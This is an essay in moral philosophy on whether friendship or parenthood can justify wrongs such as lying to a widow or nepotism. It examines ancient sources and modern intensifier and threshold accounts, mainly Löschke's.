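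Legislators probably exempted, roughly, the people they felt sorry for, rather than those who act permissibly. If the exemptions did track what is permissible, a North Carolina mother who hides her son would start doing wrong on the day a federal warrant replaced the state one, and a grandmother who hid him would have been doing wrong all along.

The omission of friends is equally weak evidence that friends matter less. A court can easily check a birth certificate, but it has no such record of a friendship, so accomplices could claim to be close friends of the robber, in many cases truthfully. German judges evidently can decide who counts as a close person, since they have to under Section 35. But they only have to do so when someone's life, limb or liberty is in danger, which happens much less often than people hiding their friends from the police.

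The German code still gives some support to the excuse account. Its drafters called some acts lawful in section 34 but did not say the same of relatives who hide someone from the police. Yet they had practical reasons for that choice, whether or not they thought a mother was wrong to hide her son. If hiding him were lawful, it would be harder to punish a neighbour who helped, and harder to explain why officers may push past her to reach him. Under section 258a, the exemption for relatives also does not apply to officials whose job involves them in the criminal proceedings, so a prosecutor who gets rid of her son's file faces between six months and five years in prison, or a lighter sentence if the court finds the offence less serious.

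## Using public office for a friend or a child

The case of the prosecutor who gets rid of her son's file resembles a story the Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation) about Chilon of Sparta, one of the Seven Sages of Greece. On his deathbed, Chilon told his friends that he had almost nothing to regret except one decision he was still unsure about. He had once been one of three judges when a friend was on trial for his life, and the law required a conviction. Chilon secretly voted to convict but persuaded the other two to acquit. He thought he had done his duty both as a judge and as a friend, but it tormented him that he had urged his colleagues to do the opposite of what he thought right for himself.

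Chilon had good reason to worry. Once he had persuaded the other judges, his own vote could no longer hurt his friend, so casting it correctly only kept his own record clean. If friendship can justify a false verdict, it can justify one from Chilon, but Gellius does not suggest that the other two judges were friends of the accused. Yet Chilon followed the law himself and persuaded them to break it. He would be easier to defend if he had voted to acquit and left the others alone, although his friend would then probably have died.

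According to Gellius, later philosophers worried a good deal about Chilon's problem. They asked whether, when and how far we may go against law or custom for a friend's sake.

### What Theophrastus and Cicero allowed

Theophrastus, a follower of Aristotle, discussed the problem at length in a work on friendship that is now lost. Gellius reports his view, partly in paraphrase and partly in the original Greek. Theophrastus held that we should accept a small disgrace if it brings a friend a great advantage, but that honour comes first when our own honour and the friend's advantage matter about equally. He thought honour was the more valuable kind of thing, but that a large advantage could still be worth more than a little honour, just as a great weight of bronze is worth more than a shred of gold.

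In this passage, Theophrastus weighs the friend's advantage against the helper's own honour, and he adds that the honour we gain by helping a friend makes up for what we lose. The translation in Sententiae Antiquae's *On Enduring Shame for the Sake of Friends* makes this plainer, with "shame or bad reputation" where the 1927 version has "disgrace or infamy". He doesn't quite go as far as saying that a great benefit to a friend can outweigh a small wrong to somebody else. A man who damages his good name by standing up for an unpopular friend bears the loss himself, whereas the widow bears most of the loss when Dave lies to her. Theophrastus may well have assumed that a disgraceful act was also a wrong one, but in Gellius's extracts he doesn't explain how to count a victim's loss.

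Gellius thinks that Cicero had read Theophrastus's book and passed too quickly over its hardest question. The main speaker in Cicero's *De Amicitia* (1923 translation), the Roman statesman Laelius, lays down a strict rule that friends should "neither ask dishonourable things, nor do them, if asked". He gives the bad example of Blossius, a supporter of Tiberius Gracchus, whom Laelius regarded as a revolutionary. Blossius asked for a pardon because he had thought it his duty to do anything Gracchus requested. When Laelius asked whether he would have set fire to the Capitol, Blossius replied that Gracchus would never have wanted that, but that he would have obeyed if Gracchus had. Laelius thinks that having done wrong for a friend is no defence, least of all when the wrong is against the state. He argues that friends are drawn to us because they believe we are good, so we can hardly appeal to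 friendship when we stop being good.

Later in the dialogue, Laelius makes an exception. If a friend's life or reputation is at stake, and what the friend wants is not altogether honourable, "we should turn aside from the straight path" to help him, provided that utter disgrace does not follow. William Falconer, who translated the work, notes that this seems to conflict with the earlier rule. The two are consistent if the rule covers ordinary requests and the exception covers emergencies. The passage also concerns friends of blameless character, and Laelius would not have counted Gracchus among them. Because Laelius says that we "should" turn aside, he seems to think that helping is required, not merely permissible.

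Gellius found this unhelpful. Everybody already knew, he thought, that one must not take up arms against one's country for a friend. He wanted to know what counts as utter disgrace and how far off the path we may go. He thought Pericles had at least been clear. When a friend asked Pericles to perjure himself in court, he answered that he would help his friends only as far as the gods allowed. Pericles treats the rule against perjury as absolute, while Cicero has a threshold but doesn't say where it lies. Critics now make much the same complaint about thresholds in general as Gellius made about Cicero.

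### Relationships as amplifiers

The intensifier account is a modern counterpart to Theophrastus's weighing. It holds that a relationship strengthens reasons we already have to help someone. Lazar (2016), in *The Justification of Associative Duties*, calls a relationship a "moral amplifier". A duty to someone close to us can require greater sacrifices than the same duty to a stranger, and it can override moral considerations that the duty to a stranger could not. He illustrates the first effect with a man on a beach who sees a swimmer caught in a rip current and would have to risk his own life to attempt a rescue. The man may not have to try if the swimmer is a stranger, but he may have to if it is his son. Lazar argues that anyone who wrongly leaves a stranger in danger damages the stranger's interests and treats him as if he didn't matter. A father who left his son would also betray him,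 which gives the father a further reason to attempt the rescue.

Other philosophers explain the effect differently. In *Justifying Partiality*, Lord (2016) argues that three rival views, which justify partiality by our projects, our relationships, or the people we care about, each help to explain why we often have stronger reasons to treat those people well. In *Relationships as Indirect Intensifiers*, Löschke (2018) proposes that a relationship makes helping less of a sacrifice. On this view, a friend's need gives us no stronger a reason to help than a stranger's, but we give up less by spending a Sunday carrying a friend's boxes, so the same reason more easily outweighs the sacrifice and we owe our friends more.

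Some invented numbers show how the same mechanism could affect a wrong act. Each act has three values: the strength of the reason to help, the strength of other people's claims against the act, and the burden on the helper. An act is impermissible if other people's claims are stronger than the reason to help. It is required if the reason to help is stronger than those claims and the burden combined. In between, it is optional, because only the burden on the helper keeps it from being required. In this example, friendship doubles the strength of the reason to help.

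| Act | Reason to help | Others' claims against it | Cost to helper | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a stranger move house | 10 | 0 | 15 | Optional |
| Helping a friend move house | 20 | 0 | 15 | Required |
| Hiding a body for a stranger | 60 | 100 | 10 | Impermissible |
| Hiding a body for a friend | 120 | 100 | 10 | Required |

If friendship doubles the strength of the reason to help, hiding the body goes directly from impermissible to required. If friendship multiplied it by only 1.7, its strength would be 102 and the act would be optional. One simple idea therefore covers helping a friend with his furniture as well as helping him with a corpse, and Löschke grants that this makes it attractive.

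His own 2018 version gives a different result. Suppose friendship halves the burden on the helper but doesn't change the reason to help. Helping the friend move house is still required, since 10 is more than 7.5. Hiding the body is still impermissible, since 60 is less than 100, and would be even if helping were no burden at all. Reducing the burden can make an optional act required, but it can't make a wrong act permissible.

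This bears on a question that Löschke raised in 2025 and left open for lack of space. He thinks the intensifier account explains why helping a friend move is a duty but not why Dave should help Carl, and he says it would be interesting to know the deeper reason. His earlier paper suggests one, although he doesn't offer it himself. When a stranger needs help moving his furniture, the only reason against helping is that you would lose your Sunday, and that loss could count for less if he were a friend. In Dave's case the reason against helping is the widow's claim to the truth, which his friendship with Carl doesn't weaken.

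### The politician's children

If relationships are amplifiers, they also strengthen our duties when those duties conflict with other people's claims. Lazar argues in his work on war that duties to protect our loved ones can justify overriding some people's rights to life, so he is among those who need to answer Löschke's counterexample to the account. A high-ranking politician can give his children lucrative government jobs that would benefit them greatly but for which they are clearly unqualified. Nearly everyone would call appointing them wrong. Yet the benefit to his children gives the politician a reason to appoint them, and parenthood should strengthen that reason. Löschke adds that Dave's act is arguably worse than the politician's would be. If the strengthened reason gives Dave a duty to hide a body, it seems to give the politician a duty to appoint his children, and he would act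 wrongly by hiring someone better.

Suppose the reason to give anyone such a job has a weight of 40, the claims of the other applicants and the public a weight of 50, and the burden on the politician a weight of 5. Giving the job to an unqualified stranger is then impermissible. If parenthood also doubles the reason, the politician is required to give the job to his own child, since 80 is more than the combined 55.

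A defender can object to the numbers, a reply Löschke does not discuss. If the job is worth only 20 to whoever gets it, doubling that gives 40, and the appointment is still impermissible. A good salary plausibly matters much less than staying out of prison. The opposing claims may also be larger than they look, because they include those of the people who depend on the job being done well. An unqualified man in charge of inspecting dams could do far more harm than Dave did. With these two points, the defender can count most real cases of nepotism as impermissible.

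If a father's reason to give his children a public post grows with the benefit to them, some post must be good enough to make the appointment a duty. Suppose a post involves no work, so nobody depends on it, and pays enough to keep his three children in comfort for life. The taxpayers' claims grow with the salary too, but each of them loses a few pennies while each child gains a fortune. Few people would think the father wronged his children by turning it down. Most would think the appointment more corrupt than a modest clerkship because it pays so much. This is hard to explain by weighing the children's gain against the public's loss, whatever numbers we start with.

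### Whether the children need the job

Cicero's exception would not cover the politician, because neither his children's lives nor their reputations are at stake. Some modern philosophers also think the degree of need matters. In a 2022 survey of work on partiality, Benjamin Lange describes the view that a duty to help a sister or a child can override a duty not to harm others at a lower threshold than a duty to help a stranger can. His example is harming someone to provide a "badly needed benefit". Löschke mentions in a footnote that relationships might strengthen the reason to prevent harm as well as the reason to benefit, but he does not pursue the idea because that would require an account of what harm is.

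Together, these remarks suggest a reply that neither contains. Perhaps a relationship helps to override other people's claims only when the person close to us would otherwise suffer a serious loss. Carl faces jail, while the politician's children would merely miss a windfall.

The reply works well for the job that pays a fortune for no work, since being rich is not an urgent need. But urgent need doesn't always make nepotism acceptable. Suppose the politician's son is about to lose his house, and his father, who has no savings, can prevent this only by making him a hospital inspector. People would sympathise with the father and still think he should refuse. Or suppose the daughter already has a government job that she can't do, and her father suppresses the audit that would get her dismissed. This would be nepotism even though he is protecting her from a loss.

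The defender can fairly say that losing a house is not as bad as going to prison, and that a bad hospital inspector puts patients at risk. If the son needed three months' work as a car park attendant, many people would let his father arrange it, as one would expect if need matters. This suggests that need explains part, but not all, of the difference between Dave and the politician, since losing his house would not make the son an acceptable hospital inspector.

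### Whether relationships strengthen every reason

Lazar writes that relationships amplify our general duties. We have a general duty to rescue strangers from serious danger, at least when it is easy, but no duty to find them lucrative jobs. On a strict reading, then, the politician has no duty to find such a job for a child, because there is no general duty for parenthood to amplify. Lazar does not offer this as an answer to nepotism, but a defender of the view could.

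If amplification applied only to interests that strangers have a duty to protect, the account could not explain its best example, the duty to help a friend move house, because we have no duty to help a particular stranger move. Lazar allows that amplification can produce a duty where there would otherwise be none, and he says that we must give greater weight to the interests of people close to us, without restricting which interests count. If a weak general duty to be helpful is enough to support a duty to help a friend move, it should also be enough to support a duty to help a friend find work.

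Parents have reasons, and often duties, to help their children find work. The politician may coach his daughter for an interview, pay for a course, or tell her which departments are hiring, but he must not use his power over appointments. The objection is to how he helps her, not to his wish that she have a good job.

### Private reasons in a public role

The most promising reply is that public roles exclude private reasons. Lazar does not discuss nepotism, but his view of duties can be used to develop this reply. He thinks that a duty ordinarily sets a "decision frame", a limit on which considerations we should take into account. For example, the fact that an invasion would improve welfare rights in the invaded country does not normally count in favour of invading, because we may not kill people for such a goal. Similarly, the politician's duty to appoint suitable people could keep his children's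 salaries out of the decision. It would then not matter how strongly he felt about their welfare or how much the job paid, a result that weighing the reasons against each other could not guarantee.

The idea also explains why we don't object to the politician's partiality as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes impartiality as a formal notion that can apply in different contexts. A minister can be impartial between applicants on Monday after devoting the weekend to his own children. Newey (2022) also proposes, in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, that close relationships can themselves be grounds for judgments about fairness. A daughter might, for instance, fairly complain if her father paid for her brothers' courses but not for hers. But she would be complaining about how he treats his children, and he could correct that without giving her a government post.

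Many similar wrongs involve no public role, so the reply does not cover them. A mother who holds no office might break into a school and improve her son's exam paper. If the exam decides his career, the intensifier account seems to require her to do it, and a rule about officials does not apply to her. The defender can plausibly say that ordinary constraints, such as those on forgery and lying, also exclude some reasons. But then the constraint on lying to the widow may exclude Carl's fear of jail, in which case nothing gives Dave a duty to lie to her.

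Dave also has a role. He can hide the body only because he works at the cemetery, where the families of the dead rely on the staff to leave the graves alone. If the politician must ignore his children when he makes appointments, it is not obvious why Dave may consider Carl when he forces open the coffin. A cemetery worker has much less power than a minister, but the role reply is about the purpose of a job, and hiding a body for a friend is not part of the purpose of Dave's. Anyone who uses the reply to explain why the politician must ignore his children will find it hard to keep Löschke's verdict on Dave.

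However, a public role cannot exclude every private reason. A judge in a capital trial has as strict a role as anyone, and if that role excluded every private reason, Chilon would have had no dilemma. Most people who hear his story think he had one, even if they think he should have let the law take its course. Lazar also leaves room for exceptions, since he says better welfare rights might count in favour of a war if the injustice were grave enough. On the most plausible version of the reply, then, a public role excludes the interests of friends and children unless something very serious is at stake for them. A friend's life might be serious enough, but a large salary is not.

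This is already close to a threshold view, which Löschke adopts explicitly. He gives up on strengthened reasons for cases like Dave's and argues that friends can reach a threshold that strangers do not. A defender of the intensifier account can concede less. She can say that a role or a constraint excludes most private reasons, and that a relationship helps to determine when the stakes are high enough for them to count. The case of the politician's children then counts against only the simple version of her account, on which every benefit to someone we love is given double weight.

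## A threshold that friends reach and strangers do not

On the intensifier account, friendship strengthens Dave's reason to help Carl. Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, looks instead at the constraints that Dave breaks. He argues that these constraints have thresholds, and that keeping Carl out of prison meets them for Dave but not for a stranger, because Dave knows what sort of man Carl is. On this account, friendship matters mainly because of what it lets friends know.

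### From Carl's accident to Dave's justification

Threshold deontologists often say that we may break a constraint only to prevent a moral catastrophe, although they think it takes much less to justify a lie than a killing. Löschke therefore uses "moral catastrophe" as a technical term for any outcome morally bad enough to make breaking the constraint permissible or required. He admits that calling an outcome a catastrophe then does nothing to justify breaking the constraint. If Carl's going to prison is a catastrophe in this sense, Dave may break the relevant constraints to prevent it, but we need some other reason to think it is one.

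Löschke finds that reason in what people deserve. He assumes that it is just when good people do well and unjust when they suffer, and the reverse for bad people. If a good person's suffering is unjust, it can in principle be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Löschke also assumes that preventing an injustice can justify breaking a constraint, which he finds intuitive but does not defend.

Löschke next assumes that we don't form close relationships with people we consider vicious. We know our friends' faults, but we think they are good people on the whole. He claims only that a person must think well of his friends, so unlike Elder, he does not need to say that bad people can't be good friends. He supposes that even gangsters think well of their friends, by finding ways to justify how they live.

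Dave has seen both Carl's weaknesses and his better side over the years, so he can judge him on their whole history. He knows that Carl did not mean to hurt Mustapha. He can reasonably conclude that a single accident does not show who Carl is, and that Carl does not deserve to have it ruin his life. A stranger can judge Carl only on the night in the kitchen. She has no grounds to assume that he is a decent person, and Löschke thinks she could reasonably conclude that he deserves serious harm for what he did.

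The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Dave can reasonably judge that Carl does not deserve to go to prison.
2. So Dave can reasonably judge that it would be a moral catastrophe if Carl went to prison.
3. So Dave can reasonably judge that he would be justified in breaking a constraint, such as the one on lying to the widow, to prevent it.
4. Because he can reasonably judge this, Dave is justified.

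A stranger cannot take the first step, so she never gets to the last. (In a few places the paper swaps the two names, so that Carl seems to be judging Dave, but the argument makes sense only with Dave as the judge.)

### Thresholds without weighing

Löschke thinks this explains why friendship can justify hiding a body but not nepotism, and he believes the intensifier account cannot explain it. His explanation depends largely on his view of what a threshold is. He finds it puzzling that constraints, if they were just very heavy reasons, would be so heavy that only a catastrophe could outweigh them. He agrees with the threshold deontologists who think that reasons are not weighed against a constraint below its threshold. On this view, the salaries of the politician's children do not count against the constraint at all.

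In a footnote he suggests how this could work. Preventing a catastrophe might be a more important type of act than refraining from torture, so it would take precedence when we can't do both. We would then be ranking two kinds of act, without adding up the good and bad in each case. He leaves the details to a manuscript called *A Relational Defense of Threshold Deontology*. Löschke's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a talk with almost the same title in Bayreuth in December 2022.

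Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are catastrophes. Nobody may bury a body to spare a good man an undeserved parking ticket. To say that prison meets the threshold and a parking ticket doesn't, we have to compare how bad each is with how bad Dave's act is. Löschke could answer that this comparison is needed to set the threshold, but Dave doesn't have to make it when he decides what to do. Similarly, the people who let ambulances go through red lights weighed lives against accidents, but the driver only has to know whether she has an emergency. This is a fair answer, but nobody has written such a rule for helping a friend hide a body, so Dave has to work out where the threshold lies as well as whether Carl's case meets it.

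The politician's children raise the same difficulty. Löschke says that their father cannot reasonably judge it a catastrophe if they miss out on lucrative jobs for which they are unqualified, so he may not appoint them. The theory supports this verdict, because missing a windfall is not suffering. But the son who will lose his house unless his father makes him a hospital inspector may be a kind and honest man who has had bad luck. His father would know this as well as anyone could, and could reasonably judge that he does not deserve to be homeless. To maintain that the appointment is wrong, Löschke has to say that losing a house is not bad enough to lift the constraint on corrupt appointments. He would probably be right, but a defender of the intensifier account who counts only serious losses can say the same thing.

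### The accident and the cruel killing

Löschke tests his theory on a second version of the kitchen scene, in which Carl kills Mustapha deliberately and tries to make him suffer as much as possible. Some wrongs are so grave that they must dominate our view of a person's character, whatever else the person has done. Dave could no longer reasonably think Carl a good man overall, so the threshold would not be met, and Dave ought to call the police.

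Few people who accept that Dave may help after the accident will dispute this, but Carl's overall character seems to matter little in either version, because what he deserves depends on what he did that night. Imagine that a delivery driver who has never met Carl is standing at the kitchen door and sees Mustapha lunge at Carl and run onto the fork. She knows better than Dave what happened, because Dave arrives later and has only Carl's word for it. She can also see, without any history with Carl, that he does not deserve years in prison. That would be true even if he were a thoroughly unpleasant cook whom nobody liked. In the cruel version, years of kindness to Dave would not make Carl's punishment undeserved.

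Dave's knowledge of Carl does give him good reason to believe Carl's story, much as a character witness does for a court. But this makes friendship useful as evidence about the accident, and the driver at the door has better evidence.

Character matters more in a case between these two. Suppose Carl, frightened and provoked, stabs Mustapha in a rage that he regrets at once. Judges often treat good character as a reason for a lighter sentence, and it is sensible to think that someone's whole life bears on how much he should suffer for one terrible act. Dave might reasonably think ten years in prison too harsh for Carl, while a stranger might think it fair. Löschke's explanation works much better for this case than for the accident. The problem for his explanation is that far fewer people would say Dave should help hide the body in this case.

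### Knowing a friend at first hand

Löschke expects the objection that anybody could learn what Dave knows. If a philanthropist famous for her good character faced undeserved punishment, it seems that everyone, not only her friends, could break a constraint to save her. His first answer is that people who read about her in the newspaper know much less than her friends, who have seen her in all sorts of situations. But a trustworthy friend could tell us about her. Löschke also considers a case like *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme. The audience would see how he behaves even when he thinks he is alone, and would know at least as much about his character as a friend does.

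Löschke's second answer is that friends have a different kind of knowledge. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, while knowledge by acquaintance comes from experiencing the thing itself. Someone who has read everything about pineapple still learns something from the first bite. Löschke's own example is a religious experience, which he thinks gives a person a certainty about God that no scripture or proof could. He also thinks acquaintance is at least sometimes more basic than propositional knowledge, because we can experience a thing before we have a concept for it. Friends may receive each other's kindness before they think of it as kindness, while Truman's audience sees his kindness without ever receiving it.

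The distinction matters to Löschke because he sets a very high standard for breaking a constraint. If we wrongly decide the threshold is not met, we let a catastrophe happen, and if we wrongly decide it is, we do someone a serious wrong. He thinks acquaintance helps us meet this standard and that propositional knowledge alone hardly ever does.

He credits the distinction to Bertrand Russell, but Russell's version gives him little help. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell says that we are acquainted with whatever we are directly aware of, without inferring anything. When you look at a table, you are acquainted with its colour and shape as they appear to you. You know the table itself only by description, as the thing that causes those appearances, so you can doubt whether there is a table but not whether you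 see brown. Russell thinks we know other people's minds only by description too. Even someone who knew Bismarck was acquainted only with sights and sounds that he connected with Bismarck's body, although Russell grants that nobody can come closer to acquaintance with another person. On this view, Dave is acquainted with the sound of Carl's voice and with his own relief when Carl lends him money, but he has to infer that Carl is generous, and the inference could be wrong. Acquaintance is attractive because it gives certainty, but here it makes Dave certain of his relief when he needs to be certain of Carl's generosity.

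Benton's account of knowing a person, in *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, fits friendship better. He distinguishes three levels: learning facts about someone from other people, learning about them by watching or hearing them, even on a screen, and knowing them personally. Knowing someone personally requires that each person has treated the other as a "you", sharing thoughts or feelings and attending to the other's. People who read about the philanthropist are at the first level and Truman's audience is at the second. However long the audience watches, they will not know Truman personally, because he never responds to them. So Löschke is right that friends have something that even a perfect observer lacks.

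It is much less clear that this is what Dave needs. Benton argues that we can know somebody personally without knowing any particular set of truths about him. In one of his examples, James comes back from a war and never learns that his sweetheart had a baby, who grew up with another family. Years later he gets to know Lydia, a girl who often comes into his shop. Lydia is his daughter, so James knows his daughter without knowing that he has one. Similarly, Dave could know Carl very well in Benton's sense and be mistaken about whether Carl is honest. What Carl deserves depends on truths about Carl, and a careful observer may know more of them than a friend.

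A friend's kindness to us can also be a poor guide to his character, because we mostly see how he treats his friends. Himmler's friends, whom Cocking and Kennett mention, probably had many pleasant evenings with him. Truman's audience has better evidence of his character, since it sees him with everyone he meets and when he thinks nobody is watching.

People who are not friends can also be acquainted with someone's virtue. A student whose fees the philanthropist pays has received her generosity at first hand, even if the two have never met. By Löschke's description, the student seems to be acquainted with the philanthropist's virtue, so the student might be allowed to lie for her when a new friend, who has only had lunch with the philanthropist twice, is not. In the film, Carl severely disappoints his mother, who has presumably known him longer than Dave has. If she and Dave both judge Carl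 from long experience and disagree about how good he is, we cannot use acquaintance to decide which of them to believe.

Friends may also be biased. *Epistemic Partialism* (Mason 2023) surveys the debate about whether good friends think better of each other than the evidence warrants. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller think that friendship can demand this. When a good friend hears a nasty rumour about you, she looks for innocent explanations and reasons to doubt the source, and on Stroud's view she believes them herself as well as repeating them to others. Mason points out that it is responsible to weigh a bad report against what you already know of someone's character. Löschke needs Dave to do only that, but Stroud and Keller think good friends go further.

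Löschke's argument faces a dilemma. If Dave's good opinion of Carl rests on things Carl has done, Dave can describe them to someone else, who can then form the same opinion. If loyalty makes Dave think better of Carl than those things justify, his opinion is not the reasonable judgment that the argument requires. Acquaintance is meant to avoid this dilemma by giving Dave evidence that he cannot pass on. Some evidence may be like that, such as a sense of how Carl looks when he is lying, but it is hard to believe that so much of our evidence of a friend's goodness is of this kind that nobody else could ever know enough to form the same opinion.

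### What differs between Dave and a stranger

Even if friends have knowledge that nobody else can get, this may not make the threshold itself agent-relative. A constraint gives way when the stakes reach its threshold, so Dave and a stranger could differ in where their thresholds lie, in how much Carl's imprisonment counts for each, or in what each can reasonably believe. The invented numbers below show how each difference could make it permissible for Dave, but not for a stranger, to lie to the widow.

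| What differs | Threshold for Dave | Threshold for a stranger | Stakes for Dave | Stakes for a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 60 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| The weight of the stakes | 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| What each can reasonably believe | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120, but she cannot tell |

Löschke sometimes describes his view in the first way, as when he writes that the friendship sets a threshold for Dave. That would mean the widow has a weaker claim to the truth against Dave than against anyone else, and nothing in the argument, including Carl's good character, supports that.

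He comes closer to the second description when he says that something can be a catastrophe relative to Dave without being one relative to others. Many people feel that a friend's ruin is worse from their own point of view. But if Carl's suffering counts for more because he is Dave's friend, the interests of the politician's children should count for more with their father, and the problems with the intensifier account return. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, urges deontologists more generally to appeal to accountability rather than rest their view on the idea that outcomes have a different value for different agents.

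Löschke's argument supports only the third description. Whether Carl deserves to go to prison doesn't depend on who is asking, and Dave is just better placed to find out. Similarly, a nurse who discovers that a patient's tablets are mislabelled may break into a locked cupboard for the right ones, while a visitor who has noticed nothing may not. The difference is in what they know, not in the threshold for breaking into cupboards.

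A defender can say that this is still a real difference in deontic status. Many philosophers think that what we ought to do depends on our evidence, and if they are right, the same lie can be permissible for Dave and impermissible for a stranger. Löschke says that friendship plays an epistemic role. But then friendship matters in the same way as the nurse's discovery, by providing evidence, and someone who got that evidence another way would have the same permission. Löschke can avoid this conclusion only by claiming that there is no other way to get the evidence.

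That claim gives an odd result in the marriage case. Löschke thinks the man's best friend may lie to his wife. Suppose again that a hotel receptionist is as certain as the friend, and on excellent grounds, that the man is good and has made a single mistake. Löschke's theory would normally forbid her to tell the same lie, because she has not experienced the man's goodness for herself. If friendship does make a difference here, it is hard to believe that firsthand experience of his goodness is the reason.

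### Reasonable mistakes

The last step of Löschke's argument infers that something is true because Dave can reasonably judge it to be true, but reasonable judgments can be false. Suppose Carl lured Mustapha into the kitchen, stabbed him, and then faked panic to deceive Dave. Dave has known Carl for twenty years and has good reason to believe him. By Löschke's four steps, Dave is justified in burying a murdered man and lying to his widow. The example of the cruel killing was supposed to show that the theory doesn't justify helping murderers, but the theory rules out such help only when the murderer's friend knows what he did.

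Most people would say that this Dave did something terrible but shouldn't be blamed for it, which means he has an excuse, not a justification. Löschke could insist that Dave is justified because nobody can act on facts he doesn't have. But that would imply that a man who helped to conceal a murder did nothing wrong, all things considered. If Löschke agrees that Dave only has an excuse, then Dave's reasonable judgment can't be what justifies him in the original case either. The justification must be that Carl doesn't deserve prison, and that would justify even a stranger who did the same thing without knowing it.

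If the justification depends on evidence, Dave also needs evidence for every part of it. Like other threshold deontologists, Löschke allows someone to break a constraint only when there is no other way to prevent the catastrophe. Dave's long friendship with Carl gives him no evidence about whether the police would believe Carl, how a court would treat the beating that came first, or what a good lawyer could do. In the film, the two men put the body in a coffin before anyone has tried telling the police the truth. A defence lawyer who had never met Carl would be better able than Dave to judge whether there was another way. In Koltonski's altered case, the police are corrupt and the prison is dangerous, so it is much more reasonable for Dave to think there is no other way, but anyone who knew the town could think the same.

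It is also unclear how sure Dave has to be. Löschke says only that the bar is very high. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, say that every moral theory needs an account of how to decide under risk, and that deontologists seem to be at a disadvantage in providing one. If Löschke's bar is a probability, such as 95 per cent, a well-informed stranger could meet it when a friend did not. If it is something else, Löschke needs to explain why we should prefer Dave's impression of Carl to a stranger's more reliable judgment.

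### The widow does not deserve it either

Löschke acknowledges that Dave harms Mustapha's family, but he does not ask whether their suffering is also a catastrophe. On his own assumptions, it seems to be. If it is unjust for a good person to suffer, it is unjust for Mustapha's widow to spend years not knowing whether her husband is dead or has left her. She has a better record than Carl, whom Löschke calls only fairly virtuous overall.

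Löschke can't reply that Dave doesn't know the widow well enough to judge her character. Strangers are supposed to judge on the situation alone, and in this situation she has lost her husband and done nothing wrong. Dave doesn't need to have known her for years to see that she doesn't deserve to be lied to about it.

He could say that prison would be worse for Carl than uncertainty would be for the family. This might be true, although it isn't obvious, and the family has two members. But his account was meant to avoid this kind of weighing. Once consequences matter, there is no reason to count only the consequences for Carl.

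Löschke's best reply is that a justified breach of a constraint nearly always harms someone who doesn't deserve it. Johnson's Janik cuts open an innocent bystander to disarm a bomb, and a threshold deontologist still thinks this is permissible. Löschke is right that the widow's innocence can't settle the matter by itself. But Janik saves 10,001 people, while Dave prevents one man's undeserved suffering by causing that of two others, which constraints forbid if they forbid anything. Harming the widow could be justified here only if Carl's suffering counted for more than hers because he is Dave's friend, and Löschke has given up that explanation.

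The theory also applies to the widow's friends. Suppose her oldest friend suspects Dave. This friend knows the widow's goodness as well as Dave knows Carl's, so by the same reasoning she may be justified in lying to Dave and searching his house. This is coherent, since people can act permissibly against each other. But it means that a good person's protection against undeserved suffering depends on who her friends are. If the widow had just arrived in the country and knew nobody, her suffering would be equally undeserved, but the theory would permit nobody to do the same for her.

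Recent work on thresholds makes such private permissions look harder to defend. *A contractualist approach to threshold deontology* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2026) starts from governments that change their tax rules after an extreme rise in prices, often with public support. It uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a social contract can be stable only if it allows departures from its rules in extreme circumstances. If that is why constraints have thresholds, it seems important that everyone can recognise when circumstances are extreme. Everyone can see prices rise, but the widow cannot check what Dave has learned about Carl in twenty years of friendship, and by Löschke's account Dave could not show her.

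### Babies and difficult friends

According to Löschke's theory, friends reach thresholds because they know each other to be good. A father whose newborn daughter is near the end of a hospital waiting list for an operation may be tempted to exaggerate her symptoms to move her up. Many people who think he may lie also think he has more right to do so than a passer-by. But a newborn is neither good nor bad, so he can't have learned by acquaintance that his daughter is virtuous, and under Löschke's theory he has no special permission to lie.

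Löschke could say that babies can't deserve to suffer, so a baby's suffering is always undeserved. This makes the threshold easier to reach, but equally so for everyone, because a passer-by knows as well as the father does that the baby has done nothing wrong. Löschke writes mainly about friendship and might explain parents' partiality differently. But he tests his theory on the case of the politician and his children, and love for a small child is probably the clearest example of partiality.

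Friends who have turned out badly raise the opposite problem. People sometimes stay friends with someone they have come to consider vicious, even if they may not befriend someone they already consider vicious. Suppose Dave has realised over the years that Carl is selfish and dishonest, but has stayed his friend. On Löschke's theory, Dave can no longer judge that Carl is a good man who deserves better, so after the accident in the kitchen he has no more permission than a stranger. This can't be right if friendship is what makes the difference, since Dave has stayed loyal when it was harder than it would have been with a nicer friend. Isserow remarked that we wouldn't want a friend whose sympathy depended on whether we deserved it, but Löschke's theory makes Dave's permission depend on whether he can judge that Carl deserves better.

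A follower of Löschke might accept this and say that bad friends have weaker claims on us. That is reasonable when a friend has done something cruel, but less reasonable here, because a selfish man no more deserves prison for an accident than a generous one does.

Löschke's gangster example is a problem for his own view too. One gangster may know from long experience that another is brave, loyal and generous to his friends, and sincerely think him a good man on the whole. To deny that this judgment is reasonable, Löschke has to say that the gangster should pay more attention to the people his friend has robbed and beaten, whom he may know about only from hearsay. That is surely correct, but it means that second-hand knowledge of how a man treats strangers can override first-hand knowledge of how he treats his friends, which greatly weakens the claim that first-hand knowledge is more fundamental.

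### Whether Dave may help or must

Löschke wants to explain why Dave has a moral duty to help Carl, but in the last step of his argument he claims only that Dave is justified in breaking a constraint. He does not explain what would turn that permission into a duty.

Lazar and Graham defend the view that when an act that would otherwise wrong someone is permissible because it is the lesser evil, it is often not required. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think you may divert it but don't have to, because you may refuse to be the one who kills. If thresholds work the same way, Dave may lie to the widow's face once the threshold is met, but he doesn't fail in his duty if he can't bring himself to do it.

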